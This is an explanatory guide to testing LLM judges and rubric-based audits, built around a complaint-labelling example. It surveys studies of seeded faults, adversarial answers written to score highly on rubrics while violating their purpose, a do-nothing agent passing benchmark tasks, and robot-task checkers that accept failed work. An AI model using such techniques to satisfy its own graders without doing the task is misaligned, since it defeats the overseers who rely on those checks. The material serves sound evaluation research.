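### Does the verdict change when it should?

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes a test based on pairs of nearly identical items. If an edit leaves the property under review unchanged, a valid judge should keep its verdict. If a small edit changes the property, so that the correct verdict is different, the judge's verdict should change too. The test produces two scores:

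S = P(the verdict stays the same, given an edit that preserves the property)

R = P(the verdict changes, given an edit that changes the property)

S measures invariance and R measures responsiveness. A judge that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two measures would give each a score of 0.5, so the paper reports S and R separately.

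Suppose the reviewer is checking the label "billing" on the charger complaint. The verdict should stay the same if "scorched the table" is changed to "left a burn on the table", but not if it is changed to "doesn't match the table", because the complaint then no longer reports a hazard and "billing" is correct. Under the original four criteria, the reviewer passes all three versions. If the same happens with other complaints, S is 1 and R is 0.

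The study tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Seven kinds of edit made a claim broader or more certain, and five were meant to change only its style. To avoid testing models against their own opinions, separate model families wrote the edits, checked them and judged the results. Three people, who did not know which sentence had been edited, decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. Their answers confirmed 246 of 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of 190 style edits. Nearly all the unconfirmed style edits were of two kinds that made sentences longer, and the study set both kinds aside as not measurable.

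The study covered seven judges and four domains. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set the cutoff between verdicts so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90. At those cutoffs, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that people had confirmed. The low R is more informative than the high S, which is partly due to the choice of cutoffs.

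| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
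| Change only the style | 5.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive judge (R = 0.561) and Llama 4 Scout the least (R = 0.093). Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The study also tested only one property, and others may be easier to judge. A low R may occur because the criteria don't mention the property or because the reviewer doesn't notice that it has changed, and R alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

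### Testing the reviewer with seeded faults

The clinical study put known errors, or seeded faults, into correct work to see whether judges would catch them. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to class diagrams, which show a software system's main concepts, their attributes and the relationships between them. The judge looks for places where a diagram does not match a written description of the system.

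1. Collect good examples. The researchers used 45 diagrams from a collection curated by experts and made five simpler ones themselves.
2. List the faults that matter. They defined 11, such as removing a class, reversing a relationship or adding an attribute from an unrelated field.
3. Put one fault into each copy. This produced 547 faulty diagrams, because three of the 550 combinations were impossible.
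4. Run the reviewer on every copy. Three models with two prompts each made six configurations and 3,282 reports.
5. Check whether the reviewer found the fault in question. A program compared a description of the seeded fault with each issue in the report and counted a close match as a catch. Its F1 was 0.90 on the 209 hand-labeled reports that the researchers had used to set its threshold.
6. Calculate the results separately for each kind of fault.

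The judges caught 82.4% of the faults overall. They caught 97.8% of the attributes from unrelated fields but only 62.3% of the missing attributes, and fewer than 73% of missing classes and relationships. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of faults. A complaints department could get a high rate by seeding its test with mostly invented categories, which the original rubric rejects, and few hazards labeled "billing".

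Delcourt and colleagues also had experts check 428 issues that the six configurations reported in ten unaltered diagrams, to see whether the method ranks judges the same way people would.

| Model, both prompts combined | Seeded faults caught | Reported issues that experts found valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 73.4% | 31.6% |

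The two methods ranked 11 of the 15 pairs of configurations in the same order, and their correlation was 0.624. With only six configurations, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The manual ranking was also uncertain, since the experts initially agreed on only 65% of the issues.

Testing with seeded faults alone can overrate a reviewer. GPT-5-mini reported many issues, so one was likely to match the seeded fault, but experts rejected nearly two thirds of the issues it found in unaltered diagrams. Similarly, a reviewer in a pass-or-fail audit would catch every fault if it rejected everything. A company should therefore put the correct originals through the same review and calculate paired discrimination, as in the support-desk study.

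For the complaint audit, staff could take 50 complaints they have confirmed as safety incidents, relabel them "billing" and write an explanation for each that meets all four criteria. If the reviewer passes most of these, staff can use its individual findings to help determine whether the rubric or the reviewer is at fault.

Reviewers should not be able to recognize the false labels by their form. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, simple programs using only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in four public test sets, where guessing would get 50%. If staff write shorter explanations for the false labels than for the real ones, a reviewer may reject the short ones without considering the hazard. Even carefully written false labels may differ from the mistakes a classifier makes.

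### Generating the tests automatically

Writing these tests by hand takes time, and a general set of tests may not fit a particular rubric. For example, adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) uses an AI agent to write tests for a specific judge. The agent reads the judge's criteria, code and some sample inputs, works out which abilities the judge needs, and then designs edits with a predicted effect on the score. In one test for a toxicity judge, it added a belittling passage without swear words to a neutral text and predicted that the toxicity score should not fall.

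Another model, GPT-5.2, then checks each test three times, with a majority vote deciding three questions: whether the test fits the judge's purpose, whether the new text makes the intended change, and whether the prediction applies to it. Ludwick and Hsiao compared the system with the Judge Reliability Harness, which uses a fixed set of tests written by people. Both systems generated tests for judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity.

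| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of tests proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Groups that passed validation | 77 | 21 |
| Groups that found a fault in a judge | 31 | 10 |
| Kinds of judge with at least one fault found | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Rank correlation with human-labeled results, 11 judges of faithfulness | 0.852 | 0.100 |

About the same proportion of each system's proposals passed validation, so SANE's advantage came from proposing more tests that suited each judge. Its ranking of faithfulness judges also used more test cases (165 compared with 55), which may explain part of the difference. No people checked the tests, so some of the faults may be GPT-5.2's mistakes.

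Tests derived from the criteria can also miss what the criteria omit. An agent that reads only the original complaint rubric has no particular reason to write a test about burning, because the rubric does not mention hazards. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its audit of programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed a task. An AI agent first wrote down what the task required, using only the instruction, and then what the program accepted, using only its code. It looked for situations where the program's verdict would not match the task's requirements and built them in the simulator. A separate model judged images of the result without seeing the code.

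In one task, a robot had to place an object on a stand. The program that checked its work tested only whether the object was horizontally close to the stand and whether the robot had received a command to open its grippers. It reported success while the robot was still holding a computer mouse 21 centimeters above the stand. Across 142 tasks, Song and colleagues found 61 defects in these programs, including 40 false accepts and 21 false rejects. Developers often test the programs on expert demonstrations, which can show that a program accepts correct work but not that it rejects incomplete work.

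The complaints department can make the same comparison on paper by writing down separately what the audit is for and what passes its rubric. Any output that passes the rubric but defeats the purpose, such as the charger complaint labeled "billing", belongs in the test set.

### Sampling the labels that passed

To estimate how many wrong labels a reviewer is passing now, the company has to independently check a random sample of the passed labels. Seeded faults only show which errors the reviewer can miss. In the complaint example, 135 of the 968 passed labels are wrong, so a random sample of 100 should contain about 14 wrong labels. Most samples would contain between 7 and 21, and even 7 would make the problem obvious.

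If staff found no errors in the sample of 100 labels, the true error rate could still be above zero. If a share w of the passed labels is wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones in a row is about (1 − w)^100. This falls to 5% when w is 0.0295, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no more than about 3%, or nearly 30 mistakes among 968 labels. The limit is about 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 labels without an error.

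A random sample can also miss errors that are rare but serious. If ten of the 968 passed labels are wrong and belong to complaints about a fire hazard, a random sample of 100 has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. The company can improve its chances of finding them by sampling risky groups more heavily, but it then has to adjust its estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose 50 of the passed complaints mention heat or smoke. Staff check all 50 and find 20 wrong labels, then check a random 50 of the other 918 and find 6. The raw error rate in the sample is 26%, but the estimate for all passed labels is (20 + 918 × 0.12) / 968, or 13.4%.

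*MemGuard* (2026) sampled by verdict instead. For each benchmark and model, the researchers aimed to select 40 runs that a verifier had passed, 32 it had failed and 28 it had marked uncertain. Two of the researchers independently inspected each run and counted false accepts separately from false rejects.

To calculate the false-accept rate, staff have to check both accepted and rejected labels. Companies may want to check only the rejected ones, since those are the ones that people complain about. Checking the 32 rejected labels shows that 17 of the rejections were mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the other 968 labels include 135 wrong ones or none.

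In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task was broken. They acknowledge that they could not estimate how often the benchmarks gave passing scores to failed runs, since every run in the sample had a failing score.

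The study's checking procedure would also work for labels that an audit has passed. Two AI models from different developers reviewed every run separately. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. The results for the other 46 runs relied on the models' agreement, which is risky if both models make the same mistakes. With a sample of only 100 complaints, staff could use the codebook to relabel every one themselves.

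### A diagnostic order

It makes sense to run the tests that need the least staff time first. Automatic signals of rubric quality, such as those in RIFT, can also point to suspicious criteria, but they don't show whether a wrong label passes the audit.

1. Submit empty or trivial outputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Some tasks required no change to the database and no particular reply, so doing nothing met every condition. The complaints department could label every complaint "billing", quote its first sentence and attach the same rule and confidence. If these outputs pass for late deliveries and burning chargers alike, the audit isn't checking the label. This test needs no human labels,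 but a reviewer that rejects such crude outputs may still accept more plausible mistakes.
2. Seed faults into correct work. This requires a few dozen complaints with labels that staff have confirmed. The faults should include the errors that would do the most harm, each with an explanation that meets the criteria, and the unaltered complaints should go through the same review.
3. Sample the labels that passed. Staff relabel them without seeing the original labels, which gives an estimate of the current error rate and may reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to seed.
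4. Review the mistakes with and without the rubric. Strong reviewers judge the wrong labels from the two previous tests both ways, which helps separate faulty criteria from application errors. The set should also include correct labels, because reviewers that simply become stricter without the rubric would make sound criteria look faulty.

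## How should criteria be written so that superficial compliance fails?

A company that wants to repair its rubric can begin by asking what wrong output would satisfy each criterion. In the complaint rubric, any wrong label can satisfy "The output gives a confidence". "The output cites a rule" excludes only labels that no rule supports, so a wrong refund label can still pass by citing the codebook's rule about refunds.

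In Rubricon, a rubric-generation pipeline by Tkachenko and colleagues, the model must look for a wrong answer that would pass and a right answer that would fail before it adds a criterion. If it finds either, it drops the criterion, rewrites it or gives it little weight. Looking for right answers that would fail guards against criteria that are too narrow. Suppose the company adds "The label is 'safety incident' if the complaint mentions burning". A customer writes that another company's charger burned out, so they ordered one from this company, and it arrived late. The right label is "delivery", but it would fail. The criterion should cover only burning caused by the company's own products.

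Rubricon also checks where the facts in an answer are supposed to come from. A criterion that only requires the answer to state a fact will reward invention if the fact is neither in the task nor common knowledge. For example, "The output gives the charger's batch number" is a bad criterion if customers often leave the number out, because it would pass a made-up number and fail an answer that honestly says "not given".

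Few criteria can exclude every wrong output on their own. For example, a criterion about the quotation can't detect a wrong category number in the software. The company therefore also has to ask whether a wrong output could meet all the criteria at once.

### Wording a single criterion

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as part of a measuring instrument, so changing the rubric changes what the same judge measures. In the paper's example, a judge uses a vague rubric that asks for helpful, factual and clear answers. It gives a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window, although the company's policy allows 30 days for electronics.

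One method audits rubrics on four axes. Structural adequacy is whether the criteria are well formed, and reliability is whether different judges reach the same scores. Preference fit is whether the scores reflect what people prefer. Adversarial robustness is how well the rubric withstands answers designed to score highly without deserving it. To assess structural adequacy, three models vote on whether each criterion covers only one behavior, has no internal contradictions, concerns something the judge can observe, is concrete enough to apply and has a clear scope.

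When a criterion fails the audit, another model rewrites it using a fixed list of seven repairs. The examples here apply them to the complaint rubric.

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | One criterion covers several things | Separate "The explanation quotes the complaint" from "The quotation fits the label" |
| Observable wording | Judges can read the criterion in different ways | Replace "appropriate label" with the codebook's conditions |
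| Applicability gate | Judges apply the criterion where it is irrelevant | "Applies only if a product caused harm" |
| Do-not-reward clause | Judges give credit for surface features | "Extra quotations earn nothing" |
| False-positive anchor | A known imitation fools the judge | "A refund request does not show that the product is safe" |
| Maximum-score cap | An output scores well despite a fatal flaw | "A wrong label limits the score to 20%" |
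| Non-compensation rule | Good results elsewhere make up for a central failure | "If the label is wrong, the other criteria cannot raise the score" |

Splitting compound criteria into separate ones addresses the most common error that Mahmoud and colleagues found, in which reviewers gave credit even though one part was missing. But some requirements belong together. Tkachenko and colleagues allow a single criterion for a place's latitude and longitude, because neither is much use without the other.

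Splitting a criterion can also cause problems if the new criteria depend on one another. Rosset and colleagues found that an agent could then lose points on several later criteria for a single early mistake. If the complaint rubric had separate criteria for the right label, the right team and the right deadline, an agent that chose the wrong label would fail all three.

Criteria most need observable wording when they concern the classifier's method. Rubricon flags criteria that an answer can meet by claiming to use a method without carrying it out, and proposes replacements that require the method's result. The complaint rubric could replace "The output confirms that the classifier checked the safety rules" with a criterion that specifies what the complaint says and which label must follow.

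The criterion should also specify where the evidence must come from. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier scores its rubric with and without the relevant screenshots to expose claims that the screen doesn't support. In one run, the agent recorded the name "Cardon" as "Caron" and lost a point when the verifier checked the page. A complaint reviewer should similarly look for hazards in the customer's own words, not in the classifier's summary of them.

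### Criteria that apply only sometimes

Some criteria don't apply to every case, such as a criterion about burning when the problem is a late parcel, but the reviewer still has to record a result. If the instructions don't say what to record, the reviewer may mark the criterion as unmet, as in an example from Rubricon. One criterion for a medical answer said that if the answer mentioned lidocaine's status as an essential medicine, it had to describe that status correctly. An answer from GPT-5.2 never mentioned it, yet the judge marked the criterion as unmet. Rubricon later removed the criterion.

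Rosset and colleagues handle such cases by marking some criteria as conditional when they write the rubric. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable, only one of the two criteria should count. The verifier finds out which condition held and leaves the other criterion out of the calculation:

score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

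Leaving out a criterion that doesn't apply can produce a different result from marking it as met. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a pass mark of 80%. Four don't apply to a complaint, and the output fails two of the other six. If the reviewer marks the four as met, the output scores 80% and passes. If the reviewer leaves them out, the output scores four out of six, or 67%, and fails.

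A conditional criterion can also fail if the reviewer misjudges whether the condition is met. If the reviewer does not treat "scorched" as a report of burning, it will mark the safety criterion as not applicable and pass the charger complaint. The reviewer should therefore have to cite the passage that triggered the condition, or state that it found none, so that staff can check its decision.

### Gates for the label

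The last two repairs in the table keep points from other criteria from offsetting a wrong label. A cap works only if it is set below the pass mark, so a gate criterion is simpler for a classification audit.

The Universal Verifier goes further by reporting both a process score for how well the agent carried out the task and an outcome verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The complaints department could likewise score explanations to help improve the classifier, but let only the criteria about the label decide whether an item passes.

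Gates should be few and easy to judge, because a single mistaken failure rejects the whole output. If the reviewer wrongly fails a correct output on each gate 2% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, it rejects 7.8% of correct outputs with four gates (1 − 0.98⁴) and 18.3% with ten.

### Should a rubric penalize mistakes?

The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so adding false claims lowered a model's score only slightly. This suggests that criteria should also test for what an answer should not contain.

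Rubricon's filter for shallow criteria flags criteria that check for declared methods, reward hedging over a definite answer, or state what a response should not do. For example, an empty answer automatically passes "Does not fabricate data". The filter would instead require the answer to use the particular figures it was given.

One of the paper's examples shows how a prohibition can favor a worse answer. A user described an allergic reaction, and one of the pipeline's criteria prohibited stating with certainty whether it was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was anaphylaxis and failed the criterion. Gemini 2.5 Flash said it "could be anaphylaxis" and passed, although a rubric written by physicians scored Claude's answer higher. With this criterion and several others added, the generated rubric ranked Gemini's answer first. After pruning removed this criterion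 and others, the rubric ranked Claude's answer first again.

Pruning had a small measured benefit. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked the same answers using the generated rubrics and expert-written ones, and pruning raised the average correlation between the rankings from 0.395 to 0.408. Pruning also removed criteria that a weak model's answers met more often than a strong model's, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the shallow-criterion filter.

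Whether a rubric rewards silence depends partly on how it awards points. Suppose it gives six points for things an answer should include and four for mistakes it should avoid. A blank answer earns 40%. If the rubric instead deducts up to four points for the mistakes and the maximum is six, a blank answer earns nothing. Both versions rank answers in the same order if scores can go below zero, but a fixed pass mark is easier to reach under the first. Rubricon's rubrics use only positive weights, so they can't deduct points for mistakes.

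Deductions don't solve the problem in the anaphylaxis example, where the criterion penalized the wrong thing. A deduction should therefore target a specific error that makes an output worse. The filter makes exceptions for necessary safety criteria and for common confusions. Rubricon's general guide to writing criteria also recommends "Does not ..." criteria for mistakes a model is likely to make.

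These exceptions cover most of what a classification audit needs. The classifier must choose a label, so it can't avoid a mistake by staying silent. Confusing "billing" with "safety incident" is also a specific, known error. A general prohibition such as "The explanation does not exaggerate the danger" would be harder to justify, because it could favor a vague explanation over a clear warning.

### Measuring how easily a rubric can be satisfied

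Clear wording does not guarantee that a criterion excludes bad outputs. To test this directly, Roy and colleagues had one model write 500 answers for each criterion that were meant to score highly while violating its purpose. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 10. A third model, which did not see the scores, then decided whether the high-scoring answers really violated the purpose. The Verified Fool Rate is

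VFR = (answers that score at least 7 and violate the purpose) / (all attempts)

They applied this test to rubrics that their system had derived from four collections of paired answers. People had marked the preferred answer in each pair for three of the collections, and an AI model had done so for the fourth, UltraFeedback. A repair had to lower the VFR on a separate set of examples. In one of the two versions, it also could not reduce agreement between judges on those examples.

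| Rubric | VFR | Agreement between judges (α) | Judges chose the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Repaired, agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Repaired for the lowest VFR | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The first set of repairs lowered the VFR by more than ten percentage points with little loss of agreement, but more than a third of the attempts still received a high score while violating the criterion's purpose. The repairs also removed the two worst of the 20 criteria, which could explain part of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because even if every attempt against those two had succeeded, the average for the other 18 before the repairs would have been 40.4%.

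These percentages could be too low or too high. A stronger attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed. But three people checked 42 high-scoring answers and agreed with only 16 of the 22 violations that the third model flagged, so some of the counted violations may be acceptable answers. Roy and colleagues also chose the repairs for their effect on this measure, so the benefit might be smaller against a different attacker.

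Closing loopholes also did not make the judges better at predicting the preferred answer, as the last column shows. One judge, DeepSeek-V3, did slightly better with no rubric (67.8%) than with the unrepaired one (65.2%) when it gave a single overall verdict. A separate repair raised average accuracy across the judges from 65.0% to 68.6% by dropping criteria that distinguished between answers without favoring the preferred one. Length is an example, since the shorter answer may be preferred only about half the time.

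Agreement between judges was also a poor guide to robustness. Roy and colleagues tested rubrics from five existing methods. The Inverse CAI rubrics had the second-highest agreement (0.558) but the highest VFR (51.7%), while the Auto-Rubric rubrics had the lowest agreement (0.319) and the lowest VFR among the unrepaired rubrics (29.7%).

The PReMISE rubrics were more specific than some of the others, but before repair they were also easier to exploit. Roy and colleagues think this is because a precise criterion gives an attacker a clear target. For example, if a criterion requires every claim to rest on evidence, an answer can imitate the form of evidence without providing any. A vague criterion is harder to target, but it also makes violations harder to identify, so its low VFR may be misleading. Roy and colleagues recommend keeping the precise wording and adding the missing exclusion.

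Each exclusion makes a criterion longer and may make it harder to apply. Roy and colleagues therefore limit a repaired criterion to 150 words, two clauses about what not to reward, and one condition for when it applies. If a complaint criterion needs six exceptions, the problem is probably in the codebook.

### Repairing a rubric from a real failure

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar test in *Rubric Armor* to improve rubrics before anyone trains a model on them. In their simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

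Their system, RubricArmor, repeats four steps for each rubric:

1. Find a failure. A model writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. Confirm the failure. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks. Another model, which sees neither the criteria nor the score, decides whether the alleged defect is present and seriously harms the answer.
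3. Repair the rubric. A model makes the smallest change that would detect this defect and similar ones. Each criterion has to cover one requirement, contain the facts needed to judge it and not overlap with the others.
4. Check the repair. The verifier scores the same answer again, and it must now lose marks. A reviewer then checks that the change caused this, that the other requirements remain and that valid alternative answers can still pass.

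The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. The system also records earlier failures and repairs so that a new change is less likely to undo an earlier repair.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on nine sets of paired answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. A rubric earned full credit for a pair if the better answer scored higher, and half credit if the two tied. They compared the full system with two simpler versions.

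| What the repair was based on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No repair | 70.1% |
| A description of a possible defect, without an answer | 71.7% |
| An answer meant to meet the rubric, without a deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| An answer that meets the rubric and has a confirmed defect | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticize its own rubric helped only a little, and on one of the nine sets it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalize good answers. The version without a deliberate defect also lacked the confirmation step, so the comparison doesn't show whether the deliberate defect or the confirmation mattered more.

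On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% while the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement did not come from simply adding criteria. The gain depended on the model that wrote the rubric. When GLM-5.1 wrote it, accuracy on the same benchmark rose only 0.9 points, from 85.4%.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with rubrics from RubricArmor and from four other methods. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. RubricArmor repairs rubrics before training, so developers could combine it with *Rubric Dropout*, which removes criteria at random during training.

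Rubricon provides some independent support for working from concrete failures. One of its stages produces a deliberately weak answer that meets the current rubric. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists the answer's problems, and the valid ones become criteria. This stage raised the correlation with expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain of any stage in the first round.

Neither study measures how many wrong classifications a repaired audit would pass. RubricArmor also uses the same model to write the bad answer, confirm the defect and repair the rubric. If that model accepts "billing" as a reasonable label for the charger complaint, it will not report a defect, so staff should confirm the failures in a classification audit. The extra work is manageable because the complaints department has only one rubric, whereas RubricArmor has to repeat its process for each question's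 rubric.

### Requirements that nobody set

A model that writes a rubric may also invent requirements. Rosset and colleagues call these phantom criteria and found them often in AI-written rubrics for web tasks. Phantom criteria lower the score of an agent that did everything the user asked, because they increase the number of points available. In an audit with a pass mark, a phantom criterion that is easy to meet can instead help a wrong label pass. For each criterion, the company should be able to point to the codebook rule or business need behind it.

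When a model wrote and scored a rubric in the same request, it tended to create criteria that suited what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues therefore have the model write the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the agent's work. A complaint reviewer that saw the label "billing" and a quotation about money before writing its criteria might require the label to reflect the customer's request, and the wrong label would then pass.

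A rubric can still be revised in response to earlier failures. For example, the complaints department can use last month's mistakes to improve its criteria, as long as it finalizes them before the reviewer sees the new outputs.

A rubric written in advance can't anticipate every problem. For example, a web agent may buy the right product but add a warranty the user didn't want. The Universal Verifier separately checks the agent's actions for such side effects and can add a criterion for them. This is an exception to fixing the rubric in advance, but the added criteria can only penalize the agent, not excuse a failure.

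Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could design the verifier's instructions, including those for writing rubrics. The agent started from blank instructions and worked for about a day, while the human expert had taken three weeks. Its verifier's agreement with human labels leveled off at a Cohen's κ of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The agent mostly made small, cautious edits and missed the structural changes that had helped the expert most. When it started from the expert's instructions instead, it improved on them. A company might therefore have staff decide what the rubric must test and then use a model to refine the wording.

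### The complaint rubric, rewritten

Before rewriting the complaint rubric, the company has to decide that hazards take priority over refunds and put that rule in the codebook. The reviewer also needs the whole complaint, the codebook and the category number stored in the software. A classification that fails any one of the new criteria fails the review.

| Original criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|
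| The label is on the permitted list | 1. The stored category number stands for the label named in the explanation |
| The explanation quotes the complaint | 2. The quoted passage appears word for word in the complaint |
| | 3. The quoted passage meets the codebook's definition of the label |
| The output cites a rule | 4. If the customer reports that one of the company's products caused burning, smoke, an electric shock or an injury, the label is "safety incident", even if the customer also wants a refund |
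| The output gives a confidence | Removed |

A program can check the first two criteria. The first still excludes invented categories, because they have no number. The fourth states the decisive rule itself, so the classifier can't satisfy it by citing a different one. If the customer reports none of the four kinds of harm, the reviewer records that the criterion doesn't apply. The company can still collect confidence scores, for example to decide which labels staff should check, but they no longer help an output pass.

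The charger complaint labeled "billing" meets the first three criteria. The number is right, the customer wrote "I want my money back", and a refund request fits the definition of billing. It fails the fourth because the charger scorched the table.

The company can then try other wrong outputs on both rubrics.

| Wrong output | Original rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A scorched table, labeled "billing" | Passes | Fails criterion 4 |
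| A late parcel, labeled "safety incident" with the quotation "three weeks late" | Passes | Fails criterion 3 |
| The explanation names "safety incident", but the software stores the number for "billing" | Passes | Fails criterion 1 |
| A charger that "gave me a jolt", labeled "billing" | Passes | Fails criterion 4 only if the reviewer recognizes an electric shock |
| A parcel damaged in transit, labeled "billing" although the codebook gives "delivery" priority | Passes | Passes |
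| A burn that appears only in an attached photograph, labeled "billing" | Passes | Passes |

The last three cases need different remedies. A better reviewer or a list of common descriptions would help with "jolt". The damaged parcel passes because the new rubric has a priority rule only for hazards. The company could add a general criterion that no other passage fits a higher-priority category, but the reviewer would then have to compare each complaint with many definitions and would probably make more mistakes applying them. The photograph case requires more evidence, because rewording the criteria won't help if the reviewer can't see the photograph.

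The new rubric also can't settle cases that the codebook leaves open, such as a charger that gets hot without burning anything.

Some correct labels will fail these criteria. Suppose the safety team has already dealt with a customer's burn, and the customer writes again because the company charged them twice for the replacement. "Billing" is now the right label, but it fails the fourth criterion because the complaint mentions an injury. The company could add an exclusion for incidents already on file if the reviewer can see those files.

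The effect on the whole audit depends on how common each error is. Suppose again that 150 of every 1,000 complaints have wrong labels, and that 100 of those are hazards treated as refunds. If the new audit catches 90 of these 100 and 20 of the other 50, it will pass 40 wrong labels. If it also rejects 34 of the 850 correct labels, 4.7% of the labels it passes will be wrong, compared with 13.9% under the original rubric. These numbers are invented, and to get real ones the company would have to run the new rubric on seeded faults and on complaints with confirmed labels, and repeat the test whenever it changes a criterion.

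## How should the review step be arranged, and what does stricter review cost?

In the invented example, the review agent still passes 40 wrong labels for every 1,000 complaints under the rewritten rubric. The company might catch some of them by arranging the review step differently. It could have a second model classify each complaint without seeing the label, use a program for part of the checking, add reviewers, or send more complaints to staff. All of these options cost money, and most also lead to more correct labels being rejected.

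### Testing the procedure or testing the label

Financial auditors face a similar choice. Suppose a firm requires a manager to sign every invoice before paying it. An auditor can check a sample of invoices for signatures or compare the invoices with the goods that arrived. Under ISA 330, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, the signature check is a test of controls, which examines whether the firm's safeguards work. The comparison with the goods is a substantive procedure, which looks for errors in the figures.

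A working safeguard protects every invoice, including those outside the sample, so testing it can reduce the number of figures an auditor has to check. But a safeguard such as a manager's signature can still let a wrong invoice through, so ISA 330 requires some substantive procedures for every material class of transactions, however low the auditor judges the risk to be. The standard also says that finding no errors in the figures is not evidence that the safeguards work.

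In the complaint audit, a test of the procedure would check whether the reviewer received the whole complaint, used the current codebook and recorded a finding for every criterion. The charger complaint labeled "billing" could pass this test. To test the label, someone has to read the complaint and decide which category it belongs in. But if staff relabel 100 complaints about late parcels and find no mistakes, they still don't know whether the audit would catch a hazard.

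*Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific analyses run by AI agents. An analysis can finish without an error message, with its output intact and available, and still report a wrong number.

### Blind relabelling and the MedCalc-Bench audit

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked both the procedure and the labels of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that asks models to compute medical scores from patient notes. To produce the benchmark's answers, GPT-3.5 matched notes to questions, GPT-4 extracted the clinical facts, and scripts calculated the scores. The researchers checked all 1,047 answers in the test set with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then sent some of them to physicians.

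| Check | What the checker saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the derivation | The note, the question, the original answer and how the pipeline had reached it | 279 answers flagged (26.6%) |
| Blind recomputation | The note and the question | 220 answers differed by more than 5%, and another 66 questions had no computable answer |
| Physician review | The note and the question, in most cases | Of 50 disputed cases, physicians agreed with 37 new answers and 10 original ones |

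In both automated checks, five copies of the model worked separately. The audit flagged an answer only if at least four copies found a clinically meaningful problem. A physician reviewed seven of the flagged answers and agreed with the criticism in every case. For the recomputation, at least four copies normally had to reach the same result, although three were enough if a fourth came close. This produced new answers for 887 questions. The researchers set aside the other 160 because the copies disagreed too much.

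The audit of the derivation could show what had gone wrong because it had access to the pipeline's intermediate steps. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script counted one part of a coma score twice. Some questions made no sense for the patient, such as a correction for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar was low. Blind recomputation shows only that two answers differ, but the original answer can't bias the model because the model doesn't see it.

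The blind check disputed 286 answers, or 27.3% of the test set, which is close to the audit's 26.6%. Ye and colleagues treat this as only a sanity check, because similar totals don't show that both checks flagged the same answers. Both checks also used the same Gemini model. If it consistently misread a scoring rule, all ten copies could repeat the mistake, and voting would not reveal it.

The physicians' results also don't represent the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose the 50 cases from those where the two answers differed most. Each case had only one physician. Even so, the new answers disagreed with the physicians in 13 of the 50 cases, so a company should not automatically replace a label whenever a blind reviewer disagrees with it.

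Training on uncorrected labels can also worsen a model's performance. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on the recomputed ones. Late in training, the first copy's answers matched the physicians' on 38.4% of the 50 cases, and the second copy's matched on 51.9%.

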